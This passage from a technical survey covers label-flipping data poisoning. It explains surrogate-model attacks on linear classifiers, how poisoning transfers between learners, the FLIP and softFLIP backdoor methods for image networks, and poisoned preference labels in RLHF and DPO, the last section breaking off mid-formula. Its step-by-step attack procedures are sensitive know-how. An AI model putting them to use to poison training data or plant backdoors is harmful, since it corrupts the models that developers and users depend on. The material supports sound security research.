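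Control of the inputs doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either. Chang and colleagues tested an older attack on SVMs that computes new inputs and adds them to the training set. At a budget of 10%, it lowered accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the ten datasets, less than half as much as ALFA or Falfa. On one dataset it took more than two hours, compared with 22 seconds for Falfa, though it did more damage there than any other attack, lowering accuracy by 15.1 points.

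## Partial knowledge of the learner

A crowd worker who labels photographs or a spammer who marks messages as "not spam" can see the data, but usually does not know which algorithm will train on the labels. Such attackers cannot run the searches described above on the victim's own learner, so they have to run them on a learner they guess is similar.

### What an attacker may be missing

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) sorts an attacker's knowledge into features, algorithm and training examples, as Demontis and colleagues do. It adds "leverage", meaning the features that the attacker can modify, not the statistical leverage of a training point. A label flipper can't modify any features, so it has no leverage in this sense. Suciu and colleagues argue that "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse for real systems. A commercial malware detector, for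 example, may combine a publicly known architecture with private training data, and may use both well-known features, such as a program's system calls, and secret ones, such as a reputation score.

An attacker can make up for most missing knowledge of the learner by training a surrogate model. The attacker chooses another algorithm if the victim's is unknown and collects similar examples if the training data are private. The attacker then uses the trained surrogate's parameters in place of the victim's. Secret features are harder to replace because the surrogate has to work without part of each input.

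An attacker who can flip a label can normally see the example it belongs to, but may not see the rest of the training set. The attacker may also know the type of model but not its settings. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) therefore treats three mismatches separately: a different family of models, a different learning rate and batch size, and a surrogate trained on only part of the victim's data.

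### Why little may be enough

For some learners, the immediate effect of a flip does not depend on the trained model at all. Logistic regression scores an input as f = w·x and minimizes the loss log(1 + e^(−yf)). The loss under the false label minus the loss under the true one is

log(1 + e^(yf)) − log(1 + e^(−yf)) = yf.

The gradient of yf with respect to the weights is yx, so a flip shifts the example's gradient by yx whatever the weights are. For half the squared loss, ½(1 − yf)², a flip changes the loss by 2yf and shifts the gradient by 2yx. With several classes, flipping a label from "truck" to "car" adds x to the gradient for the "truck" weights and subtracts x from the one for the "car" weights, again whatever the weights are. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves a similar identity for the preference labels used to train language models, for models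 of a certain simple form.

With the hinge loss, flipping an example's label shifts the gradient by 2yx if the example lies inside the SVM's strip and by yx if it lies outside. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly where the strip is to work out the size of the shift, but not its direction.

These shifts add up. After an attacker flips a set S of labels, logistic regression minimizes its original loss plus w·u, where

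u = Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the flipped examples.

Two sets of flips with the same u therefore produce exactly the same model. An attacker who has the data and features can compute u without knowing anything else about the learner.

In the five-point example, this is enough to predict which flips reverse the model. The five values of yᵢxᵢ add up to 9. Because the loss is convex, its minimum lies on the side of w = 0 towards which it slopes down. For logistic regression, the slope at w = 0 is −4.5 with correct labels and flips add u to it, so the model reverses when u exceeds 4.5. For half the squared loss and for the hinge loss, the slope is −9 + 2u, which gives the same condition. A penalty on large weights doesn't change the condition, since its slope is zero at w = 0. Flipping the far point (u = 5) reverses all three learners at any regularization setting, while flipping the four near points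 (u = 4) reverses none.

With more than one feature, the attacker knows the push from a flip but not how far the model will move in response. Least squares with a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² illustrates this when there are two uncorrelated features whose squares sum to 400 and 4 over the training set. A flip moves each weight by 2x/(s + λ), where x is the flipped example's value for that feature and s is the feature's sum of squares. Suppose example A has features (10, 0) and B has (0, 1).

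| Penalty | Movement from flipping A | Movement from flipping B |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| λ = 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Flipping B's label moves the model ten times as far as flipping A's when there is no penalty, but only half as far when λ = 100. An attacker who doesn't know λ can't tell which flip moves the model farther. Even an attacker who knows this can't tell from it whether the movement causes mistakes on new inputs.

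This missing knowledge is limited, though. The influence formula estimates the effect of flipping example i as c·(yᵢxᵢ), where the vector c depends on the learner and the attacker's goal but is the same for every example. For a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, the attacker can rank all 4,601 labels by estimated effect using just 57 numbers and an offset. The surrogate only has to get the direction of c roughly right. The estimate ignores interactions between flips, so it is less reliable for large budgets.

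*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* uses the same arithmetic against a model that many participants train together. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient that honest labels would give and makes the label flips that most oppose it. Because the shifts from individual flips add up, the attacker can find these flips without a search, and they are provably the best choice for that objective in that round. But the attacker has to know the model's current parameters. The paper suggests that an attacker without them could train a surrogate on the examples it controls, and that the attack would probably be weaker, but it reports no test of this.

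### Flips computed on a surrogate model

Zhao, An and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models*, tested how well label flips transfer between learners. Their attacker has the whole training set and all the features, and lacks only knowledge of the learner's algorithm.

The attacker first trains a model on the training set with every label reversed. Its weights, w*, serve as the target, and the attacker looks for flips that turn the victim's weights w towards them by maximizing the cosine of the angle between the two. An attacker who wants particular mistakes can instead learn w* from chosen inputs with the desired wrong labels. The search, called projected gradient ascent (PGA), works as follows:

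1. The attacker gives each example a random number zᵢ between 0 and 1, which represents a fractional flip.
2. The attacker flips the labels with the largest zᵢ, within the budget, and trains the surrogate on the result.
3. The attacker estimates how a small change in each zᵢ would affect the cosine, and moves all of them a step in the direction that increases it.
4. The attacker cuts the values back to between 0 and 1, shrinks them if their sum exceeds the budget, and returns to step 2.

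The estimate in step 3 relies on writing a trained linear model as w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ is the weight of example i. If the αᵢ stay fixed, changing label i moves w in proportion to αᵢxᵢ. Retraining changes the αᵢ too, so this is only an approximation. For an SVM, the estimate is zero for every example that is not a support vector, a limitation it shares with the fractional-label search of 2015.

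When the attacker had full knowledge of a linear SVM, PGA did more damage than ALFA or the best of 50 random sets of flips. On one dataset of 10,000 examples, flipping 30% of the labels with PGA cut accuracy from 90% to 30%.

To test transfer, Zhao, An and colleagues computed flips using five surrogate models: a linear SVM, logistic regression, a least-squares SVM (also linear), and SVMs with polynomial and RBF kernels. They then trained eight kinds of victim model on each set of flipped labels. The table shows the victims' accuracy on Skin, a dataset of 5,000 examples with three features, after the attacker flipped 30% of the labels.

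| Flips computed on | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | Least-squares SVM | Polynomial SVM | RBF SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 56% | 59% | 58% | 59% | 58% | 71% | 70% | 56% |
| Logistic regression | 57% | 59% | 57% | 61% | 78% | 70% | 70% | 56% |
| Least-squares SVM | 46% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 46% | 67% | 69% | 46% |
| Polynomial SVM | 90% | 60% | 69% | 52% | 77% | 69% | 75% | 45% |
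| RBF SVM | 94% | 90% | 88% | 91% | 38% | 76% | 69% | 58% |

Flips computed on the RBF model cut that model's accuracy to 38% but left the linear SVM at 94%. Flips computed on the linear SVM cut both below 60%. The other two datasets, with 690 and 4,601 examples, show a similar pattern. Averaged over all three datasets, flips from linear surrogates left linear victims with 50% accuracy and nonlinear victims with 60%. Flips from nonlinear surrogates left linear victims with about 77% and nonlinear victims with 64%, even though the 64% includes cases where the surrogate and victim matched. An attacker who knew nothing about the algorithm would have done best to assume it was linear.

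The scores appear to measure accuracy on the training examples with their original labels. A model that memorized every training label, including the false ones, would therefore be wrong on exactly the flipped 30% and score 70%. The nearest-neighbour classifier scores between 69% and 71% in 14 of its 15 tests. In the software that Zhao, An and colleagues used, this classifier copies the label of the single nearest training example by default, so here it would return each example's own training label. Its column therefore contains almost no information about performance on new inputs, and the decision tree's may not contain much more. A score well below 70% means the model also misclassifies many examples whose labels the attacker didn't flip.

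The transfer table has no row for random flips, so it doesn't directly show how much the surrogate contributed. The contribution was probably large on Skin, because by the squared law, 5,000 labels with 30% flipped at random are about as informative as 800 clean ones, which is plenty for a linear model with three features. Random flips alone could have done more harm on the dataset of 690 examples with 14 features.

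Zhao, An and colleagues also kept the best of 50 runs of PGA for each attack. They do not say whether they judged the runs on the surrogate or on the victim. An attacker without access to the victim could judge them only on the surrogate.

### When the wrong surrogate works better

In 7 of the 15 cases where the table includes a matching surrogate, flips computed on some other surrogate did more harm. On Skin, flips computed on the least-squares SVM cut the linear SVM to 46%, while flips computed on the linear SVM itself left it at 56%. On the email dataset, the polynomial SVM scored 76% under its own flips and 62% under those for the linear SVM. Some of these differences are only a point or two. But an attacker with full knowledge could have used the same flips, so the larger differences show that PGA's attacks with full knowledge were far from optimal. One reason is that PGA maximizes an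 angle instead of the number of mistakes, and another is that it can stop at a set of flips that no small change improves.

Vasu, Seetharaman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Data Subversion Attack Against Binary Classifiers*, found something similar with a different search. Their attacker also knows the data and features but not the algorithm. It first trains boosted decision trees, a sequence of small trees that each correct the previous ones' errors, and narrows the search mostly to examples that the trees already fit well. It then chooses flips much as ALFA does, using a surrogate. Vasu and colleagues tried five learners as both surrogate and victim on five datasets, with 30% of labels flipped. The boosted trees' error was within two points of 30% in 23 of 25 tests, which suggests that this study also measured error on the training examples and that the trees had memorized the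 flips. Among the other four victims, a mismatched surrogate raised error more than the matching one in 9 of 20 cases. On the email data, for example, naive Bayes had an error of 62.5% with flips computed on logistic regression and 42.3% with flips computed on naive Bayes itself.

Flips computed on the wrong surrogate could also do no damage. On Skin, flips computed on an SVM gave logistic regression an error of 7.6%, slightly below its 8.3% with clean labels, while flips computed on logistic regression itself gave 43.9%. This may be another case of a surrogate with a curved boundary failing against a linear victim, since Vasu and colleagues used the scikit-learn library, whose SVM uses an RBF kernel by default.

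They also ran PGA against logistic regression at the same budget, and on two of three datasets it did much less damage than Zhao, An and colleagues had reported. The errors were 31%, 38% and 39%, compared with the 47%, 52% and 41% implied by the original accuracies. Keeping the best of 50 runs may explain part of the difference.

### Why attacks transfer

Demontis and colleagues explain transfer by comparing gradients. Their attacker adds new training points and adjusts the inputs, not the labels, to raise the victim's loss. If a small adjustment has size ε, the loss rises by about

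ε × ‖g‖ × cos(angle between g and ĝ),

where g is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the altered input and ĝ is the gradient that the attacker computed on the surrogate. With full knowledge the cosine is 1. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.5 would do half the damage.

The size of g depends only on the victim. For a given learning algorithm, weakly regularized models tend to have larger gradients and are easier to poison. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, depends on both the surrogate and the victim. They also consider how much the surrogate's loss varies with its training sample, since an attack tuned to one sample may fail on another.

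They tested this explanation on 500 images of handwritten 8s and 9s, to which the attacker added up to 125 poisoned images. Better-aligned surrogates did more damage, and the best ones usually had about the same level of regularization as the victim. The changes caused by a new sample mattered less than alignment. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing how strongly the victim's model is regularized. In some cases, an attack computed on a surrogate again did more damage than one computed on the victim itself. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to smoother surrogates, on which the search is less likely to get stuck at a mediocre solution.

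The argument carries over to labels, except that a label flipper chooses L labels from a list instead of making a small adjustment in any direction. Let dᵢ be the harm to the victim from flipping label i, and let d̂ᵢ be the surrogate's estimate of it. The attacker flips the L labels with the highest estimates, so neither the order within those L nor the scale of the estimates matters. The attack therefore tolerates more error in the estimates than the cosine suggests, as long as the surrogate ranks the right labels near the top.

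Alignment may also explain why linear surrogates transferred better than curved ones. Flips computed on a linear model all push in roughly the same direction, so they tend to mislabel a whole region, which a curved model can learn too. Flips computed on an RBF model bend its boundary in several places. In a linear model, those pushes can largely cancel out, and for logistic regression only their sum u matters. In an artificial example with two features, Zhao, An and colleagues found that the flipped points were mostly extreme ones in two clusters, and that PGA chose very similar points for all five learners. This fits the explanation, but they did not measure alignment.

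### Taking away one piece of knowledge at a time

Suciu and colleagues withheld knowledge of the learner's features, algorithm and data from an attacker, one by one. The attacker wants a detector to classify a particular malicious Android app as harmless, and adds to the training set harmless apps that share some of that app's features. Unlike in label flipping, the labels of these apps are correct. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attempts.

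| What the attacker lacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| The regularization setting | 35% |
| The training algorithm | 33% |
| 90% of the training examples | 27% |
| All of the training examples, with a similar sample instead | 21% to 29% |
| 40% of the features | 12% |
| 80% of the features | 3% |

Hiding the features protected the detector far better than hiding the algorithm. It also made it hard for attackers to tell that they were failing, because 79% of the attacks succeeded on the surrogate even with 80% of the features missing. On small photographs, however, hiding the outer part of each image made little difference. Attacks succeeded 63% and 71% of the time, compared with 70% for full knowledge, and with only 100 targets these differences could be chance. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the edges of a photograph contain less information about its subject.

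Secret features would probably also hinder an attacker who flips labels, because the push yx includes them. The flip still acts on those features, but the attacker can't predict how. The percentages for altered inputs don't carry over to flipped labels, though, because the two attacks are too different.

More recent tests have mostly varied the architecture. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the attacker uses a surrogate to choose which training texts to insert a trigger into, and leaves the labels unchanged. The choices transferred well among three transformer language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, but generally less well to those three from an LSTM, an older type of network. For FLIP, the backdoor that changes only labels, Dey and Islam write that the surrogate need not share the victim's architecture, but *Breaking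 the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports that FLIP failed unless the two architectures were similar.

The next table sorts label-flipping results by what the attacker knew. The datasets, budgets and measures of damage differ, so only the two rows from Zhao, An and colleagues are directly comparable.

| What the attacker knows | Flips | Result | Source |
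|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the learner or the inputs | 20% of labels, at random | Linear models lose 5 to 7 points of accuracy, a random forest less than one | Khan and Abusaqer |
| What the classes mean | 48 trucks relabelled as cars | 95.7% of test trucks classed as cars, though the clean model may also have missed them | *Poisoned Acoustics* |
| Data and features, not the algorithm | 30% of labels, from four mismatched surrogates | Linear SVM scores 46% to 94% on Skin | Zhao, An and colleagues |
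| Data, features and algorithm | 30% of labels, from a matching surrogate | Linear SVM scores 56% on Skin | Zhao, An and colleagues |
| The model's current parameters and gradients in every round | 5% of labels or more, chosen anew each round | Generally a larger drop in accuracy than from random flips | *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* |

The attacker in the last row has an advantage besides knowledge, because it can choose new flips in every round as the model changes, whereas someone who edits a stored dataset chooses once. The same study also varied how much of the data the attacker could reach. In a test on handwritten 0s and 1s, the attacker controlled a share k of the examples and could flip at most a share b of those, or kb of all examples. For the same kb, a larger k often did more damage than a larger b.

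An attacker who controls more of the training examples can do more harm with the same number of flips because there are more labels to choose from. If 10% of all labels are flipped, an attacker who controls only a tenth of the examples has to flip every label in that tenth, and with two classes that is the same as flipping labels at random. An attacker who controls half the examples can flip the most harmful fifth of that half. An annotator who labels much of a dataset and falsifies a few carefully chosen items may therefore do more harm than one who falsifies everything in a small batch, even if both change the same number of labels.

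## Choosing labels against deep neural networks

Greedy flipping and similar searches train the victim's model many times, which takes little computation for an SVM but a lot for a deep network. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) reports that a typical network in its experiments on small photographs took about 40 minutes to train on a graphics processor. At that rate, choosing just the first flip by testing all 450,000 possible single flips on CIFAR-10 would take about 34 years of processor time. The measurements would also be nearly useless, because two networks trained on the same labels can differ in accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, enough to hide the effect of one flip. This variation arises because the networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order.

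The influence formula avoids retraining but assumes a convex loss, which a deep network does not have. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* tests attacks that add altered inputs to MNIST. With a budget of 3%, an attack that relies on convexity lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.8 points, but that of a small convolutional network by only 0.06, after 246 hours of computing. A second attack, which works backwards through the training steps and does not need convexity, took 2,153 hours to lower the same network's accuracy by 0.09 points. Two older attacks also did less damage at a fixed 3% as the training set grew, which is another reason for caution about SVM results from a few hundred examples.

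### Lowering a network's overall accuracy

The same study tested label flips as an availability attack. It added mislabeled points, equal to 3% of the training set, to the clean data. The table compares the resulting loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with the loss from the study's own attack, which alters inputs but keeps their labels.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Loss from false labels | Loss from altered inputs |
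|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

The study concludes that neural networks are robust to label flips, but it tested a weak version of the attack. Every correct label stayed in the data, and nobody chose the flips for their effect on the network. On MNIST, the rule was to relabel each digit y as 10 − y, which leaves 5 unchanged and maps 0 to 10, which is not a valid label.

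The two MNIST networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points when trained on as many false examples as true ones. Such small losses are hard to reconcile with the stated rule, under which sevens would be labeled "7" and "3" equally often and nothing in the data would show which label was right. The run probably used scattered labels instead, in which case it repeats what Rolnick and colleagues found about random noise.

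*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* is a better test of chosen flips. Its attacker makes the flips that most oppose the honest gradient in each round, and with several classes must also pick a wrong label for each image. The gradient has one row g_c for each class c. Relabelling an image x from class y to class c scores

g_c·x − g_y·x,

and the attacker gives each image its highest-scoring wrong label, then makes the flips with the highest scores. The paper derives this rule for a model without hidden layers, but it also worked on a two-layer network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaged over six runs, the chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones.

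These flips also did damage when the server combined the participants' gradients with a median or a trimmed mean, which are meant to ignore outliers. In those tests, they did almost as much harm as an attacker who can submit any gradient. According to the paper, this is because a false label on a real image still produces a plausible gradient. The attacker's gradients were on average between 0.04% and 2.8% larger than the honest ones, too small a difference for a limit on gradient size to catch. However, the experiments scaled every image to the same length, and the advantage over random flips can shrink without that step.

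An attacker who edits a stored dataset must choose all the flips before training begins. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) chose such flips by training a network on the correct labels and tracking how badly each possible label fit each image over many epochs (passes through the training data). They then selected the images with the worst-fitting labels and gave each one its worst-fitting label. For example, a truck is relabeled "frog" if the network consistently gives it almost no probability of being a frog. This resembles flipping the examples farthest from an SVM's boundary. It also assigns each selected image to its least likely class, whereas a single prediction is usually easiest to change to the second most likely class.

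In a three-class illustration, the false labels formed clusters far from the boundaries. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped this way, networks fitted the false labels before the correct ones, the reverse of the usual order with random flips. Zhang, Song and colleagues report that accuracy also dropped sharply under 11 training methods designed for noisy labels.

Most attackers could hope to flip far fewer than 40% of the labels. It is still unclear how much an attacker can lower a deep network's overall accuracy by flipping a few percent of the labels, chosen once before training. In October 2026, *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) still described label poisoning as underexplored for graph networks, which classify items partly by their links to one another. Zhao and colleagues point out that even an attack the owner notices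 is costly, because the owner usually sees the abnormal test error only after paying for the training.

### A trigger that no training image contains

The evidence is much stronger for backdoors. In an ordinary backdoor attack, the training data pairs the trigger with the false label. An attacker who can change only labels has no training images that contain the trigger.

An attacker can get round this by using something already in the images as the trigger. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) did this for multi-label classification, using a combination of categories as the trigger, such as "pedestrian", "car" and "traffic light" in one photograph. The attacker falsifies the labels of training images that contain the combination. Whenever the combination appears, the trained model then misses an object, reports one that isn't there or confuses two. The method needs no optimization and no knowledge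 of the model. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that this is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because the attacker cannot add the trigger to an image of their choice. With one label per image there are no combinations to use, and according to Jha and colleagues the attack reduces to relabelling random images of one class as another.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* proposes a trigger that works for single-label classification and that an attacker can add to images later. The attacker computes a weighted sum of the pixels in the bottom-right corner of every training image, using random weights, and relabels the 5% of images with the highest sums as the target class. A network trained on these labels learns the corner pattern as a shortcut. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 assigned the target class to 89.9% of test images whose sum was already high, and to 48.2% of test images that the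 attacker had edited slightly to raise the sum. Before the attack, both figures were about 10%. The attacker needs the images but no knowledge of the victim's network. However, the trigger has to be a pattern that already occurs in the images, and the paper warns that some complicated kinds of data augmentation may severely disrupt the shortcut.

### How FLIP chooses labels

In FLIP, the method of Jha and colleagues, the attacker first picks a trigger and a target class. In the main experiments, the attacker wants the network to classify trucks with the trigger as deer. Ideally the attacker would search for the labels that maximize the trigger's success plus some multiple of ordinary accuracy, but improving the labels step by step would mean tracing each label's effect through all of training. FLIP instead takes on the easier task of finding labels that make a network train much like one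 with an ordinary backdoor.

In the first stage, the attacker trains an ordinary backdoored network, which the paper calls an expert. The attacker copies all 5,000 truck images in CIFAR-10, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them "deer" and puts them in the training set. The attacker then trains the expert on this data for 20 epochs, saving its weights every 50 batches. The attacker uses the expert only to prepare the attack, since the victim will train their own network.

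The second stage fits labels to the expert's path. The attacker picks one of the saved sets of weights, θ, at random and takes two separate training steps from it. One uses a batch that includes triggered trucks and leads to θ′. The other uses the same batch with the triggers removed and adjustable labels in place of the originals, and leads to φ′. These are soft labels, meaning that each one spreads its weight over all ten classes. The attacker adjusts them to reduce

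‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²,

the squared gap between the two steps relative to the length of the expert's own step. Then the attacker picks another set of weights and repeats. Each adjustment looks only one training step ahead, which keeps the computation small. If the gap were zero everywhere, a network trained on clean images with these labels would follow the expert exactly and acquire its backdoor. In practice it drifts away, and the method relies on the drift being slow.

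Relabeled clean images can substitute for triggered ones because a training step depends on the sum of the gradients from all the examples in a batch. In logistic regression, two sets of label flips that change the summed gradient by the same amount produce the same model. FLIP uses a similar effect in a deep network by searching for labels that give clean images a combined gradient close to that of the missing triggered truck images.

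The third stage turns soft labels into flips. Each image's score is the value of its strongest wrong class minus the value of its correct class, both taken before conversion to probabilities. The attacker flips the m images with the highest scores, each to its own strongest wrong class. These flips need not go from truck to deer, although most do. In one set of 1,500 flips that Dey and Islam examined, 1,209 of the new labels were "deer".

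The published experiments used up to 50 experts, but with a single expert the whole procedure takes just under an hour on one graphics processor. An earlier version approximated the network with a kernel. Its running time grew with the square of the number of classes, and it was practical only for two classes.

### What the choice of images adds

The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, a fairly small image network. The trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole image. "Success" is the share of test images of trucks with the trigger that the network classifies as deer, averaged over ten training runs. The random attack relabels randomly chosen truck images as deer.

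| Labels flipped | FLIP: success | FLIP: accuracy | Random trucks: success | Random trucks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.4% | 92.3% | | |
| 300 | 54.9% | 92.1% | | |
| 500 | 87.2% | 91.7% | 7.7% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 90.7% | 16.2% | 91.0% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 89.9% | 23.0% | 90.0% |
| 2,500 | | | 42.9% | 87.6% |
| 5,000 | | | 94.9% | 83.0% |

With 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, FLIP's trigger worked almost every time. Jha and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 1.8 points, though their results table implies 1.7. If all of that loss fell on trucks, which make up a tenth of the test set, the network would misclassify about another 17% of trucks without the trigger. It therefore still recognises most ordinary trucks, unless gains in other classes hide a larger loss. The same number of random truck-to-deer flips reduced accuracy by about as much, but the trigger worked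 only 16.2% of the time. Informed selection made a far bigger difference in this experiment than in any of the SVM tests.

CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training trucks, so 5,000 random truck flips relabel all of them. The network then presumably calls trucks deer with or without the trigger, so the 94.9% at this setting does not really reflect a backdoor. Accuracy falls from 92.4% to 83.0%, close to the ten points it can drop when a network misclassifies all of one class in ten.

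An attacker might also flip the trucks that already look most like the trigger. Jha and colleagues tried this, measuring resemblance by multiplying each image by the trigger, pixel by pixel, and adding up the results. It did little better than random choice, with 17.9% success at 1,000 flips and 32.0% at 1,500. FLIP's scores were more informative, and flipping the highest-scoring images worked far better than ignoring the scores or flipping the lowest-scoring images.

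The attack's success also depends on the trigger. Small black-and-white patches in all four corners were easier to implant than the wave and worked 95.3% of the time after only 300 flips. Dey and Islam reproduced the result for the wave but not for the patches. In a single run with 1,500 flips, their patch trigger worked only 32.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original. Their patch changed nine pixels, the size of one corner patch, which may explain the difference.

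Changing the colours of three scattered pixels made a poor trigger, with 21.2% success at 1,000 flips and 29.9% at 1,500. Jha and colleagues call this trigger challenging for label-only attacks. It alters the image least of the three triggers, and FLIP can only combine the effects that existing images have on training. Few of those images are likely to contain anything like three isolated dots of particular colours.

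FLIP also worked, though less efficiently, when the attacker wanted the trigger to make the model classify images of any class as deer. The attack succeeded 58.1% of the time with 500 flips and 95.6% with 1,500. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it succeeded 57.0% of the time with 1,500 flips.

### What the FLIP attacker can do without

The attacker did not need to know the victim's starting weights or the order of the batches for any of these results. Using many experts, each with its own random start, is meant to make up for not knowing them, but one expert worked nearly as well as 50. At 1,000 flips, the success rate was 98.0% with one expert and 99.6% with 50. The expert does need some training. At 1,500 flips, labels fitted to an untrained network gave 22.4% success, about the same as flipping the labels of random trucks. One epoch of training raised this to 86.8%, and five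 epochs raised it to 99.6%.

Jha and colleagues then gave the attacker the wrong architecture. ResNet-18 has about 20 times as many parameters as ResNet-32 despite its lower number, and VGG-19 is larger still. The vision transformer is a different kind of network. Its owner had pretrained it on another dataset and trained only its last layer on the flipped labels.

| Attacker's network | Victim's network | Success, 500 flips | Success, 1,500 flips |
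|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-32 | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-32 | 74.5% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| VGG-19 | VGG-19 | 21.4% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-32 | VGG-19 | 23.1% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-32 | Vision transformer | 14.5% | 40.2% |
| VGG-19 | Vision transformer | 16.7% | 30.7% |

Against ResNet-18, labels computed on a ResNet-32 did better than labels computed on ResNet-18 itself, 98.0% to 82.4%. The gap is several times the standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. With only 150 flips, the ResNet-18 labels did better, 13.1% to 4.8%. Attacks on linear models have also done better when computed on a different model from the target, which Demontis and colleagues traced to smoother surrogates, on which a search is less likely to get stuck. The much smaller ResNet-32 may be a smoother surrogate here, though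 nobody has tested this. An attacker with full knowledge could do better than 82.4%, since that attacker could also compute the labels on a ResNet-32.

VGG-19 was hard to attack even with a matching expert, so most of the low success there comes from the victim rather than the mismatch. The paper has no matching attack on the vision transformer, so the 40.2% there could have either cause. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* claims that FLIP fails unless the two architectures are similar. The transfer between ResNet-32 and VGG-19 lowered success by only 6.5 points, but the transformer result gives the claim some support.

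The optimizer, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights, mattered little. When the victim used a different optimizer from the one the attacker assumed, the attack's success rate at 1,500 flips was 99.0% for ResNet-32. When the attacker was wrong about both the optimizer and the architecture, the rate was 99.7% if the attacker assumed ResNet-32 and the victim used ResNet-18, and 89.2% the other way around.

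In another test, the attacker had only part of the training set while the victim trained on all of it, and the missing data weakened the attack more.

| Share of the data the attacker has | Success, 500 flips | Success, 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.9% | 21.8% |
| 40% | 45.2% | 74.1% |
| 60% | 68.4% | 92.4% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 98.5% |
| All | 87.2% | 99.8% |

Losing 40% of the data weakened the attack about as much as using ResNet-18 to attack ResNet-32, and losing 80% made it little better than flipping the labels of random trucks. Jha and colleagues conclude that the right flips depend more on the data and the trigger than on the details of training. But an attacker who lacks an image can neither use it in the calculation nor flip its label, and the test doesn't separate these two effects. An attacker with 20% of CIFAR-10 has about 1,000 trucks to choose from, fewer than the 1,297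 that FLIP flipped in the set that Dey and Islam examined. Separating the effects would require testing an attacker who can see every image but change only some of the labels.

### Labels from a teacher model

In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns from the outputs of a larger teacher network instead of from human labels. Researchers had regarded this as a defence against backdoors, because the student trains only on clean images. Jha and colleagues confirmed that an ordinary backdoor does not pass from teacher to student. Their backdoored teacher responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time, while the student that learned from it responded 0.2% of the time.

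A teacher's outputs are soft labels, so an attacker who controls them can skip FLIP's rounding stage. The resulting attack, softFLIP, mixes the soft labels from the second stage with the correct ones. If the correct label has a weight of α, a larger α makes the attack weaker and harder to notice. With a ResNet-18 student and the wave trigger, the results were:

| Weight of the correct label (α) | Success | Accuracy |
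|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 93.0% |
| 0.6 | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.8 | 86.1% | 93.7% |
| 0.9 | 33.6% | 93.9% |

At α = 0.8, softFLIP beat FLIP's best result with a matching ResNet-18 expert, which was 82.4%, and the student's accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Each label still gives the correct class at least 80% of the weight, so someone who checked only the top class for each image would find no errors. However, softFLIP has a larger budget, since it can alter the label of every image, while FLIP changes 3% of them. Even at α = 0, where softFLIP is least constrained, the three-pixel trigger reached only 44.5% success on a ResNet-32.

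These experiments gave the student the altered labels directly. An attacker who can only share a teacher model would also have to build one that produces those labels on the student's training images.

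## Flipped preference labels in language model training

Many of the labels used to train language models record which of two answers to a prompt an annotator judged better. A flip marks the other answer as better. The obvious attacker is a dishonest annotator. As in any two-class problem, the attacker chooses only which labels to flip.

### Reward models and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training fits the scores to the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula,

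probability that y beats y′ = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

For example, a two-point lead means an 88% chance of winning. The developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The reference is usually the language model as it was before this stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, the loss for one comparison is −log σ(z), where

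z = β [log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))].

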